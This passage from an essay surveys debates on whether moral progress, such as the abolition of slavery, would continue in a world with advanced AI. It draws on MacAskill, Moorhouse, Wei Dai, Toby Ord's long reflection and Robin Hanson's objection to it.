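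Advice from AI might help people notice their own mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI will very probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human. They note that many apparent moral disagreements may come from factual errors or faulty reasoning, which AI could point out. Condorcet wanted to delay emancipation because he feared that freed slaves would take revenge, and an adviser with better evidence might have persuaded him that the delay was unnecessary.

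But people often didn't lack evidence. Many Britons of the 1780s already thought slavery wrong, and most Americans who say they would ban factory farming still eat its products. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that people may deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity or interests. A slaveholder with a brilliant AI adviser could have asked it how to defend slavery.

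Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company that builds AI models can choose which positions they will argue for, and so influence a dispute even when both sides have equal access to the models. In the 1830s, Southern postmasters refused to deliver antislavery pamphlets. A company that refused to let its model argue for a cause would have similar power over everyone who relied on the model.

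### Will whatever worked before work again?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give three explanations for the spread of liberal values that would not apply in a world with very advanced AI. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that depended on luck, and modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Industrial societies may favour liberal values because those values help their economies, but this might no longer be true once human labour had no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to one another to make trade easier and war less likely.

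They also doubt that even a mechanism that did produce moral progress would be enough to solve the remaining problems, many of which concern beings that cannot speak for themselves. Progress could still continue, because people who already have rights could use them on behalf of others, as British petitioners did for enslaved people. But beings that cannot speak for themselves have usually gained protection only where it required little sacrifice from other people, and freeing digital minds might require a lot.

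MacAskill puts more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth as it is while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. He sees threats and concentrated power as the main dangers to such bargains. Like electoral bargaining, these bargains also exclude anyone with nothing to offer, so animals and digital minds would depend on someone else choosing to spend resources on them.

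### Dai and Ord on continuing the old process

Wei Dai thinks people are not yet fit to build very powerful AI, and that more time to think would not be enough to change that. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai lists flaws that people would have to fix first: they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. Dai adds that much of what people call morality is competition for status, and that flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them.

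Dai's main reason for hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" on such problems over a very long time. If nobody gains the power to derail that progress permanently, it might continue until people are ready to reshape the universe. But Dai does not claim to know why the progress happened, so it is hard to say what people would have to preserve.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that this is very close to what he means by the long reflection. He credits philosophy, politics, civil society and religion with dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, and wants that messy process to continue. He thinks people could do somewhat better than leaving it entirely alone, but he is wary of giving it a formal structure, which could make it more likely to get stuck.

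The long reflection is therefore more like undirected change than it first appears. Ord wants much the same process, but with thousands of years available and protection from irreversible mistakes. He would delay superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) until it was safe enough, and meanwhile develop narrower tools, such as programs that prove theorems.

Dai and Ord disagree about what should come first. Ord would protect humanity from the most urgent dangers and then let it think. Dai answers that humanity will not be secure until these flaws are largely corrected, because people who still have them could settle on the wrong values or stop thinking too early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

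Ord's optimism rests mainly on the last three thousand years. He argues that if people remove the traps and "give the process long enough, we should get there". But over most of that time rulers needed workers and soldiers, and every generation died. A society that delayed superintelligent AI would keep more of those conditions than one that built it, which favours Ord's plan, but it would not keep all of them, since narrower tools could still replace workers and lengthen lives.

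### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson calls the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is common because many small choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to something extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government.

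He also thinks such a regime might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to think of it as right. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision indefinitely.

Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed what Hanson criticizes, a ban on all new technology until the reflection is over. They want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, until people can judge the risks.

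This answers the objection that the long reflection would freeze society, but not the concern about enforcement. Governments would have to stop every country and company from building superintelligent AI, perhaps for thousands of years, and whoever enforced this would hold great power. Even a limited ban might slow moral change. The EA Forum post *the long reflection as the great stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to make moral progress. Cheap printing and growing wealth helped past reformers, though Ord's plan would allow most inventions of that kind.

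Hanson's point about small choices also weakens the case for leaving moral questions to undirected change. Factory farming grew out of such choices, and abolishing it now would be very expensive. If small choices about digital minds added up in the same way, an economy could come to depend on the labour of these minds before anyone asked whether they could suffer.
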